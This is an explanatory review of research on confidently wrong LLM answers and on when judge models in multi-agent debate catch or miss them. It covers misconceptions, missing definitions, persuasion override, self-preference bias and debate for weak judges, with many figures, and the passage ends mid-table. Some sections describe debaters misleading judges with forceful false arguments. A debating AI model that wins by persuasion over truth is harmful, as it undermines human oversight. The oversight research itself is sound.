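Reasoning may explain why wrong answers agree, but not why a model prefers a particular wrong answer. One possible cause is a misconception that appears often in its training text. For example, Dar es Salaam used to be Tanzania's capital, so the training text may include many sentences that describe it as the current capital. The model's high confidence in that answer would then accurately reflect what it learned.

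*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For Qwen2-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, token entropy 0.52 and P(True) 0.64. With the same model, P(True) scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on three sets of more ordinary questions, so P(True) seems to work particularly badly on misconceptions.

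However, Cho and colleagues gave the model right and wrong answers to read instead of having it generate its own. This design may explain some of semantic entropy's weakness here, since the measure is poorly suited to telling apart two supplied answers to the same question.

A probe of Qwen2-7B's internal states reached 0.94 on the same questions, so those states contained information about which answers were right that was missing from the model's output probabilities. That information is harder to use on other questions, where probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five post-trained models tested. Probes also require access to a model's internal states, which companies rarely give their users.

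More samples are unlikely to help with a misconception, because the model will keep repeating it. A reliable reference work can correct it, though a web search may return pages with the same mistake. A different model, even one from another company, may share the misconception. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used probes to read models' verdicts on true and false claims. The rate of false agreement, where two models accept the same error, was 9.8% within model families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%.

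Ding found some confident errors that GPT-4.1 shared with Anthropic's Claude models on graduate-level science questions, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. On one of these questions, every model chose D although the answer key gave B. The key may be wrong, so some of the confident errors that benchmarks record may be correct answers.

### Missing information

A model can also be confidently wrong because it lacks a fact. Huang and colleagues found that post-trained models made confident errors most often about fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. A second model can help if it has learned the fact. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* reports that on MMLU, a multi-subject exam, scoring answers by how improbable they were under a second model gave an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first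 model's own token entropy.

The choice of second model made a large difference. When a one-billion-parameter Llama answered trivia questions, its own token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.85. Checking the answers with Llama-3-8B raised this to 0.94, but using Qwen2.5-7B's surprisal instead lowered it to 0.74. Qwen was more accurate than the small Llama, but it may not have learned some of the correct answers.

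Sometimes the missing information is in a document that the model hasn't seen in full. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only this clause may say that the distributor must report use of a similar name that isn't on the list. That is a reasonable reading of the clause but wrong under the contract, and the clause contains no sign that a definition is missing.

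To control what the models had seen, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash incorrectly answered 44.2% of questions about redefined common words, compared with 25.3% for invented words and 14.8% for words with their usual meaning. Unlike an invented word, which at least looks unfamiliar, a redefined common word gives the model an obvious wrong meaning to use.

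On 456 of these questions, disagreement among ten samples and low stated confidence each had an AUROC of about 0.62. For redefined common words, the figures fell to 0.56 and 0.46 respectively. Lucky guesses explain little of this weakness. If a model with accuracy *a* guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, and each guess has a chance *c* of being right, Althoubi shows that the model knows a fraction *K* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) of the answers. No signal from the model can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so AUROC can't exceed *K*/*a* + ½(1 − *K*)*c*/*a*. With four options and DeepSeek's accuracy of 71.5%, this limit is 0.93.

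Wu and Xiao measured the option probabilities of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its uncertainty was barely better than chance at predicting which questions about redefined words the larger models would get wrong (AUROC 0.52 to 0.54). They didn't measure the log-probabilities of DeepSeek's own answers.

More samples corrected some of the errors. DeepSeek's first answers to the full set of 761 questions included 229 errors, and 93 of these came back in all ten further samples. A majority vote still left 142 questions wrong. The definitions helped far more, as these results for the same 761 questions show:

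| Text added to the question | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | – | – |
| Definition from the source | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| DeepSeek's own explanation of the term | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

The model could apply a definition but couldn't supply the right one itself. Definitions from real contracts helped less, raising the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra from 78.7% to 84.0%. They fixed 163 of 320 errors but turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract that the model still hadn't seen. Some questions were also faulty. Two models checked 20 of the contract questions against their sources, and both supported the answer key for only 13.

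A second model that sees the same incomplete text is a weak safeguard, especially if it is weaker than the first. DeepSeek also gave wrong answers to 78% of the synthetic questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors overall, so it correctly answered about half of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong. A stronger second model can therefore catch many of a weaker model's errors.

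A model's confidence can become more useful for detecting errors once the model has the information it needs. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, reports its own confidence, which detected its errors on the synthetic questions with an AUROC of 0.64 when no definitions were given. With a short explanation based on the source, the AUROC rose to 0.82. Jev also got different questions wrong in the two conditions, so the rise may not mean that its confidence became better calibrated. Looking up definitions only when a model seems unsure would miss many of the cases that need them.

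### Known facts overridden by context

The errors that Simhi and colleagues studied are different, because the models had previously answered the same questions correctly. In the follow-up, *HACK*, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "polar bear" when asked for Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Across three models and four kinds of prompt, 4% to 14% of previously correct answers became wrong. The original prompts contained three example questions and the new ones only one, so the added wording may not have caused all of these changes.

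Confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues compared a prompt in a child's voice with one about two students taking a test. They measured confidence by token probability. For Mistral-7B on trivia, 28% of the questions with a confident error under either prompt had one under both, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. Of the methods they tried for rejecting uncertain answers, the one based on how much repeated samples varied missed the most errors.

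Drawing more samples from the same prompt is therefore a poor remedy, but asking the question in a plainer prompt should often work, since the models first answered correctly that way. Outside evidence could also correct these errors, though the model doesn't need it to know the answer. Experiments in *HACK* support this. Adjusting the models' internal states corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions they had previously answered correctly, but only 5% to 7% on questions they had never answered correctly.

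A different model may help more with these errors than with a shared misconception. In a comparison of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the errors two models made on questions both could answer overlapped by only 9% to 16%. The comparison covers all such errors, not just the confident ones.

A debate transcript can also override a fact the model knows, and unlike the prompts in these experiments, it may contain arguments for the wrong answer. In the Tanzania debate, Model B answered "Dodoma" until it read Model A's points about the port and the embassies. Its final log-probability for "Dar" could be close to zero even though it would still answer "Dodoma" without the transcript. Asking it again without the transcript would reveal the conflict, but not which answer was right.

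## When can a judge model catch a confident error, and when is it fooled?

A model's log-probabilities reflect its mistaken beliefs as well as its correct ones. A judge model can catch a confident error if it knows something the debaters don't, or if it has a rival answer or a source document to compare with the response. Otherwise, it can only assess how convincing the response is.

### Three ways to use a judge

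A judge that grades one response by rubric, as in Keramati and colleagues' study, can find faults visible in the text, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasons given. It can find a false statement only if it knows, or can work out, that the statement is false. The difference shows up in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), where GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a chatbot's answers about student policies from 0 to 2. On groundedness, or whether the policy text supports the answer, GPT-5.4 had that text and averaged 1.67, close to the raters' 1.63. On correctness, it was more generous, averaging 1.44 against the raters' 1.24.

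Graders with similar average scores can still disagree about particular answers. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two graders each pass half of the answers, they would agree on 50% by chance, so agreement on 75% gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.5. Kappa between GPT-5.4 and the raters was 0.40 for groundedness and only 0.14 for correctness.

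In the second set-up, the judge chooses between two responses. This helps when the responses disagree, because the disagreement shows which claim needs checking. A judge that compares the opening answers in the Tanzania debate has to decide between Dar es Salaam and Dodoma. But the judge has to pick a winner even when both responses are wrong. If it compares the final answers, which both name Dar es Salaam, it can only pick the better-written wrong answer.

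The third set-up gives the judge a reference answer. With "Dodoma" in its prompt, the judge only has to detect that "Dar es Salaam" doesn't match, however confident or well argued the response is. But someone must already have the right answer.

A source document can partly replace a reference answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. A judge given only this reply flagged no error in any of three runs. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the error, citing a range of $100 to $300 per square foot in one of them. The reply was cautious and fluent, so its wording could not have revealed the error.

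Kumar and colleagues then measured how much the source helps a judge, using claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. They scored each judge by averaging the share of unsupported claims it flagged and the share of supported claims it left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Even the best judge without the source did worse than the weakest judge with it, so using a stronger judge does not make up for a missing source on errors of this kind.

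### Questions the judge can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judge models can grade answers to questions they get wrong themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Experts marked 1,200 responses from six models as right or wrong. Five of those models then served as judges.

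In one condition, GPT-4o answered each question itself and used that answer as the reference when choosing between a right response and a wrong one. Its kappa with the experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly but 0.16 on those it had answered incorrectly, so it was a much less reliable judge when its own answer was wrong.

Harder questions may also be harder to grade, which would lower agreement even if the judge knew the answers. The effect of different references helps separate these explanations. The table shows the judges' kappa with the experts on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, split by whether the judge had also answered correctly.

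| Reference given to the judge | Judge answered correctly | Judge answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Taken from another question | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Altered to be wrong | 0.22 | 0.24 |

When judges couldn't answer the question themselves, a correct reference raised kappa from 0.22 to over 0.50, so most of their difficulty came from not having the answer. A model could write the reference, but someone had to check it. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the existing test and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

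These results are a particular problem for debates among copies of one model. If the judge is another copy, it probably can't answer the questions that all the debaters get wrong, because acting as judge doesn't give it the missing knowledge.

### A forceful falsehood against a plain truth

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested judges with arguments designed to mislead them. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. One agent received the right answer and explained it neutrally. Another received a wrong answer and defended it forcefully, using emotional language and expressing no doubt. A judge then read the two explanations in random order, picked one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The same model played all three roles.

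The persuasion override rate (POR) is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also wanted to count confident mistakes more heavily, so they multiplied two measures of the judge's confidence. The first is its stated confidence rating divided by 5. For the second, they used the log-probabilities of "Answer A" and "Answer B" as the judge's final verdict, rescaled the two probabilities to sum to 1, and took the larger. If the judge states a confidence of 4 and the larger probability is 0.92, its combined confidence is 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

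With *c*ᵢ as the combined confidence on question *i*, the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate is

CW-POR = (sum of *c*ᵢ over the questions judged wrongly) / (sum of *c*ᵢ over all questions).

Suppose the judge picks the false answer on one question out of four, with confidence 0.736, and the right answer on the other three, with confidences 0.54, 0.48 and 0.48. The POR is 25%. The CW-POR is 0.736/2.236, or 33%, because the judge was more confident in its mistake than in its correct verdicts. If its confidence in the mistake had been 0.20, the CW-POR would have been 12%.

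A judge can have a high CW-POR because it is often wrong, although Agarwal and Khanna interpret a high value as showing that it is confidently wrong. The measure equals the POR multiplied by the judge's average confidence when wrong and divided by its average confidence overall. Two judges that make the same number of mistakes therefore have the same CW-POR, even if one is equally unsure of every verdict and the other is equally certain of every verdict. Dividing the CW-POR by the POR would isolate the effect of confidence. In the example, the result is 1.32, meaning confidence was 32% higher in the mistake than on average.

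The test covered five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, with word limits on each explanation ranging from 30 to 300. For most of the models, CW-POR was lowest at 90 to 120 words. Above that, it rose for Mistral 7B, stayed comparatively low for Phi-4 14B, and rose moderately by 300 words for Llama 3.2 3B and Granite 3.2 8B. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short explanations contain too little to distinguish truth from falsehood and that long ones leave more room for rhetoric. Both agents had the same word limit, so a preference for the longer response is unlikely to explain the pattern.

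The judges' token-based and stated confidence were both usually higher when they were right than when they were wrong, but Phi-4's stated confidence remained fairly high when it was wrong. A model that resists persuasion relatively well can therefore still give little warning when it fails. Most models also had a higher CW-POR on the questions that TruthfulQA does not label as adversarial, so judges can be fooled on ordinary-looking questions too.

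The false answer always had the forceful defender, so the experiment doesn't show that forceful language caused the mistakes. A model that already believed the misconception might have picked the false answer whatever the tone. One question asked for the historic Spanish football club whose name starts with "Real" and whose kit is white and black. The right answer was Real Unión, and the false one was the far more famous Real Madrid. To measure the effect of tone, the experimenters would have had to swap the styles on some questions, defending the truth forcefully and explaining the falsehood neutrally.

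### When criticism helps the judge

A judge may recognize a mistake in a solution even if it couldn't have solved the problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer then argued for its solution. In the debate, a copy of the same model acted as critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution and explained why. The judge, a weaker model, read the arguments and marked the solution right or wrong.

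Accuracy would be a poor measure here because a judge can score well by approving everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 70% and catches no errors. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. This judge gets 0.82 on the right solutions and 0 on the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.41.

The table shows how much debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy. It also shows how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had done its own checking rather than summarizing what the participants wrote.

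| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

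The last two differences could be due to chance. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge accepted a smaller share of wrong solutions, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, so this kind of judging doesn't require being able to find the answer.

A companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes one success. The task was to build a rooted tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's code rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and a trivial case, then approved the code. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every node except the root is a child of the root. With three nodes, the smallest sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so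 a sum of 3 is impossible, but the code would accept it. The judge worked through this case and rejected the code.

In one failure with the gpt-oss models, the critic correctly objected that the code gave the wrong output for *n* = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for that input, though the code had no such rule. It then confidently rejected the objection, so having the right criticism in the transcript wasn't enough for the judge to catch the error.

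Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge has to check the criticism. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so their effects are hard to separate. In the successful pairings, the judges' macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, but the judges would have had the same result if they had adopted the critic's verdicts without checking. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, so adopting its verdicts would have gained little. The tree example is better evidence that checking matters than the comparison across pairings is.

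The size of the benefit also depended on the judge's instructions. When these were simpler, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge did better in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler instructions. In the successful pairings, 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same when the rebuttals were removed. One independent criticism therefore seems to provide most of the benefit, without the repeated exchanges that can lead debaters to conform.

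These tasks suit judges because a critic can offer a small calculation that shows whether an answer is right. In the Tanzania debate, a critic's statement that Dodoma is the capital would be just another assertion to a judge that didn't already know. The study shows that judges can catch more errors with a critic's help, but it didn't measure how confident the proposers were, so the errors caught may not have been the most confident ones.

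### Is the judge's approval independent evidence?

How much a judge's high grade adds to a high token probability depends on whether the two tests make the same mistakes. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and each test passes 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If the tests' mistakes are unrelated, on average 70 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 56.7 right answers and 30 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 wrong ones pass both, so 4.5% of the approved answers are wrong. If the judge passes exactly the same answers as the log-probability test, 63 right answers and 9 wrong ones pass both, so 12.5% of the approved answers are wrong, the same as with one test.

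Some overlap seems likely, because judges tend to favour text that they find predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' judgements with people's existing votes on pairs of chatbot replies. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Voters preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of the pairs with a winner, so the few it lost may have been close calls, which could explain some of the gap. Even so, the gap is much larger than for the other seven models.

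Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judge models prefer their own replies because the text is familiar, not because they wrote it. They compared the perplexity of the two replies in each pair, which is low when the text is predictable to the model. Most of the six open models in this test favoured the reply with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than human voters. For most of them, the preference was about as strong when neither reply was their own. Tests with newer Llama models gave similar results. The explanation remains untested for GPT-4, which had the strongest preference for its own replies, because its perplexity wasn't available.

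Perplexity is calculated from the mean log-probability, so this bias directly links the two signals. A debater repeating a familiar misconception may assign its tokens high probability, and a judge trained on similar text may assign the same text low perplexity and score it too highly. The signals would then agree even though neither had detected whether the claim is true. Wataoka and colleagues studied general preferences, often about style, so their results don't show how often this happens with false statements. They suggest giving a judge's verdict less weight when the text has low perplexity for that judge, but they didn't test this.

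A judge may also make the same error as the debater. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined using one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong picked the same option 60% of the time on average. At that rate, a judge that is wrong on half the questions a debater gets wrong would accept 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the debater's errors because it had made them too.

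This kind of grading overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, particularly those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A judge that reads the reasoning might do better than one that only compares options, because it could detect a mistake in an argument for its own answer or accept a sound argument for another one.

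### Order, length and popularity

Details that have nothing to do with correctness can also change a verdict. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, had judges compare two responses, then changed one feature of the prompt and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the results on 480 pairs were:

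| Change to the prompt | Verdict unchanged |
|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the responses | 77.2% |
| Lengthening one response without improving it | 73.6% |
| Adding that most people favour one response | 72.8% |

These figures probably overstate the biases, since a judge that samples its words can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. Swapping the order of the answers is an easy check, and Krumdick and colleagues recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different winners. The effect of popularity is harder to avoid in a debate, because a transcript that gives the judge the agents' reasoning also shows when they all end with the same answer.

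### The limits of reference answers

Giving the judge a correct reference answer is the best supported remedy, but judges don't always follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade responses only by whether they matched the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with the wrong ones. It often rejected responses that matched the wrong reference, apparently because that reference contradicted what it had learned. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen3-30B's fell from 98.6% to 49.3% without reasoning and from 99.0% to 85.2% with reasoning.

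Ignoring an absurd reference could be useful outside an experiment, where references sometimes contain mistakes. It would be more worrying if a judge rejected a true reference because of a misconception it learned in training. Another test by Lee and colleagues suggests that this is less common. They took questions that the judge had answered differently from the original reference, and replaced the reference with the judge's answer. Grading accuracy was nearly the same with either reference, so the judges seem to have followed a reference that contradicted their own answer about as well as one that agreed with it. They may have had low confidence in their own answers, or recognized the right answer once it was provided.

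A reference also works best when a question has one right answer. News summaries can be good in many different ways, and Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge a correct reference summary was no better than giving it no reference. When the judge had the original article, adding the reference summary removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. The judge presumably flagged acceptable differences from the reference as errors. Many debates are also about questions with no single correct wording or choice of facts.

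References can still help a little with open-ended responses. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compared ways of prompting 11 open judges to choose the better of two responses. Two prompts without a reference averaged 71.2% and 72.3% accuracy, and two existing prompts with a reference averaged 74.0% and 74.8%. The paper's own method did better than all four and raised agreement between judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. But judges that share a wrong reference would also agree more, so higher agreement isn't a benefit in itself.

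### Judges from other families

Using a judge from another company avoids only some shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that two models from the same company were 2.2 percentage points more likely to make the same mistake on one leaderboard and 6.6 points more likely on another, after accounting for their accuracy and other features. The average rates of agreement on errors were 60% and 42%, respectively, so most of the overlap remains when the companies differ. Accurate models also tend to share errors, so a strong judge from another company may be the best choice and still miss many of the debaters' mistakes.

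A different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialized decision models, including TypeSafe AI's Jev, which reports its own confidence. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. A decision model from a second company showed a similar pattern, and passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains. Possible explanations include shared training, ambiguous rubrics, and disagreement among the human raters whose grades counted as correct.

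Some evidence favours mixing judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families followed human ratings more closely than one large judge did. It also cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable grades that correlated only weakly with a human panel's grades. Getting the same grade twice from a judge is therefore no better a safeguard than getting the same answer twice from a debater.

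### Panels of debating judges

If debate can improve answers, it might also improve judgments of them. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model judge each case, read one another's reasoning and revise their verdicts for up to ten rounds. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between this debate and a majority vote among seven copies that didn't debate, on four text-based tests. One of these, *JudgeBench*, pairs responses that differ in factual or logical correctness rather than in how much people like them.

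| Judge model | BIG-Bench | JudgeBench | LLMBar | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.3 | +2.1 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −4.4 | +0.2 | +3.6 | −3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.8 | −1.9 | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | +0.8 | +1.9 | +4.1 | +2.3 |

Across 22 comparisons, including those from two further tests with images, debate did better in 15, worse in six and the same in one. The average gain was only 0.3 points, largely because of Llama's loss on BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Gemini, the strongest of these models, improved on all six tests, by 2.1 points on average. Hu and colleagues suggest that debate helps most on difficult tasks where the judges initially disagree. That fits the gains on LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which response follows an instruction, but it doesn't explain why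 debate made Llama so much worse on BIG-Bench.

Hu and colleagues also prove that debate beats a majority vote if certain conditions hold. At least one judge must begin with reasoning that fits the correct interpretation of the task better than any other. Every judge must also assign the task a higher probability under the correct interpretation than under any wrong one. This second condition largely excludes shared misconceptions, which lead every judge to favor a wrong interpretation. The proof also treats the judges' responses as independent once the interpretation is fixed, although judges that read one another's reasoning can copy its mistakes. The model of Choi and colleagues instead ignores the quality of arguments and predicts no average gain from debate. Neither set of assumptions fits real judges exactly, and the mixed results lie between the two predictions.

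After two rounds of debate, the seven judges were usually either all right or all wrong about a JudgeBench pair, so a panel's unanimity was weak evidence that it was right. Gemini's panel was right on only 68% of these pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

Ma and colleagues found that debate also made judges more sensitive to irrelevant changes. When the Qwen judge debated with GPT-4o-mini as its critic, the share of its verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped fell from 77.2% to 62.1% after one round, and was still only 64.2% after three. They describe this as amplified bias, but the prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, which may itself have made verdicts less stable. As an alternative to debate, they had another model read several judges' independent verdicts. Its biases were similar to a single judge's when it selected one of those verdicts, but smaller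 when it wrote its own.

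## What happened when both signals were measured on the same debates?

Log-probabilities and a judge's grades are worth combining if they respond to different faults. To compare them, Keramati and colleagues recorded both for the arguments in a set of debates about school essays. They published the results in two workshop papers, *The Confident Liar* and the more detailed *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026). The more detailed paper reports each set of essays separately, and nine of the ten main numbers in *The Confident Liar* are averages of two numbers from it. The papers therefore describe one experiment, and neither replicates the other.

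The experiment measured confidence in arguments rather than answers. The judge's instructions told it to ignore whether the debater's position was correct, and Keramati and colleagues didn't compare either signal with the debates' final answers. They could therefore find arguments that a model wrote with high token probability but the judge considered bad. Such an argument may or may not lead to a confidently wrong answer.

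### One essay through the debate

The essays come from ASAP, a public collection of student writing scored by trained raters. Only sets 7 and 8 have scores from several raters for separate traits, such as ideas, organization and conventions (spelling, punctuation and grammar). In set 7, seventh graders wrote 1,569 pieces about patience, each scored on four traits. In set 8, tenth graders wrote 723 true stories involving laughter, each scored on six traits. Each debate concerns one trait of one essay, so using every essay would give 6,276 debates on set 7 and 4,338 on set 8. Keramati and colleagues don't report how many they ran.

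One essay in set 7 is about a student's impatient horse. *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) prints a debate about this essay from a related essay-scoring system with the same roles. The trait being scored is ideas. The Constructor, called the Advocate in that system, goes first and is instructed to argue only for the essay's strengths, without giving a score. It quotes the description of the horse and the student's account of failing to train it. The Auditor, which may name only weaknesses, reads this argument and objects that the essay is mostly about the horse's impatience and shows little of the student being patient. The Synthesizer reads both arguments and gives the essay a score of 2.

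GPT-4o-mini wrote the Constructor's and Auditor's arguments, and Keramati and colleagues recorded the log-probability of every token. GPT-5-mini then graded both arguments.

The debaters are not allowed to give a score, so their log-probabilities do not directly measure belief in the answer. The Constructor has to praise the horse essay even if the same model, asked neutrally, would give it the lowest score.

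### Features and grades

Keramati and colleagues analyzed the log-probabilities in different windows of each response, such as the first three tokens, the last half or the whole response. For each window they computed the mean, median, minimum, maximum, range, variance and standard deviation, as well as the slope of a straight line fitted to the values. The table shows three of these features for two possible openings, with invented log-probabilities and one token per word.

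| First three tokens | Log-probabilities | Mean | Maximum | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the Advocate | −0.20, −0.02, −0.01 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| The essay demonstrates | −1.90, −0.10, −0.70 | −0.90 | −0.10 | 1.80 |

The second opening has a lower mean and a much wider range, mainly because "The" was a less likely first word. The companion paper's rankings include six windows. Combined with eight statistics, these make 48 features, though some are nearly duplicates.

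The judge saw the debater's instructions, the essay, the trait's rubric and the finished argument. It gave 1 to 3 points for each of three criteria:

- instruction following, or whether the debater kept to its role and obeyed its rules;
- justification quality, or whether explicit reasoning connects the evidence to the conclusions;
- evidence grounding, or how precisely the argument refers to the essay, with two specific references enough for 3 points.

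The Constructor's argument about the horse might score 8 out of 9. It might earn 3 points each for instruction following and evidence, but only 2 for justification, because it treats an impatient horse as proof that the essay explores patience. The judge also raises a critical-failure flag, which sets the total to 0, if it finds invented evidence, a severe contradiction, a clear breach of instructions or incoherent text. Quoting a sentence that isn't in the essay, for example, would reduce the Constructor's score from 8 to 0.

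The two papers give different instructions for the debaters. In *The Confident Liar*, the Auditor must use evidence that the Constructor hasn't cited, and both debaters must divide their responses into labelled sections. The companion paper's prompts have neither rule. The Auditor in the horse debate reuses two of the Constructor's quotations, so it might lose a point for instruction following under the prompts in *The Confident Liar* but not under the companion paper's. Since the results in the two papers match, it is unclear which prompts produced them.

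### How confidence changed within a response

In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati and colleagues plot the average token probability at each position. Both debaters start with high confidence, which drops sharply within the first 50 tokens as the substance of the argument begins. It then levels off, and after about token 550 it swings widely. Between tokens 100 and 400, the Constructor's average is about 0.05 higher than the Auditor's. Keramati and colleagues suggest that support is more predictable than criticism, which can go in many directions. But the Auditor always speaks second, so the experiment can't separate the effects of role and speaking order.

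They also suggest that the volatile ending may contain useful information about the argument's quality. A simpler explanation is that few responses are long enough to reach it. The Constructor's argument about the horse has about 370 words, probably fewer than 500 tokens, so a response of that length would contribute nothing to the average at token 550. An average over a few long responses will swing widely even if nothing unusual happens in any of them.

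The companion paper's graph supports this explanation. Keramati and colleagues stretched or compressed every response to the same length before averaging, and the later part of the resulting curve is fairly flat, with a small rise in confidence at the end. But resizing also smooths the curve somewhat, so a count of the responses that reach each position would be better evidence.

Responses differed most in their first few tokens. Keramati and colleagues use this to explain why features of the opening were often the best predictors of the judge's grades. A feature has to vary between responses to be a useful predictor, but this variation could also come from different ways of starting a sentence.

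### Which features went with good grades?

Spearman's rank correlation compares how two measures rank the same responses. It is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table shows the strongest correlation with each grade and the highest AUROC for detecting critical failures.

| | Constructor, set 7 | Constructor, set 8 | Auditor, set 7 | Auditor, set 8 |
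|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.394 | 0.373 | 0.163 | 0.176 |
| Justification quality | 0.353 | 0.284 | 0.266 | 0.231 |
| Evidence grounding | 0.242 | 0.336 | 0.114 | 0.092 |
| Total | 0.379 | 0.320 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Best feature for these grades | Median, whole response | Range, first 3 tokens | Range, first 3 tokens | Range, first 3 tokens |
| Critical failure (AUROC) | 0.849 | 0.759 | 0.638 | 0.630 |
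| Best feature for failures | Maximum, first 3 tokens | Median, first 5 tokens | Mean, first 3 tokens | Median, first 5 tokens |

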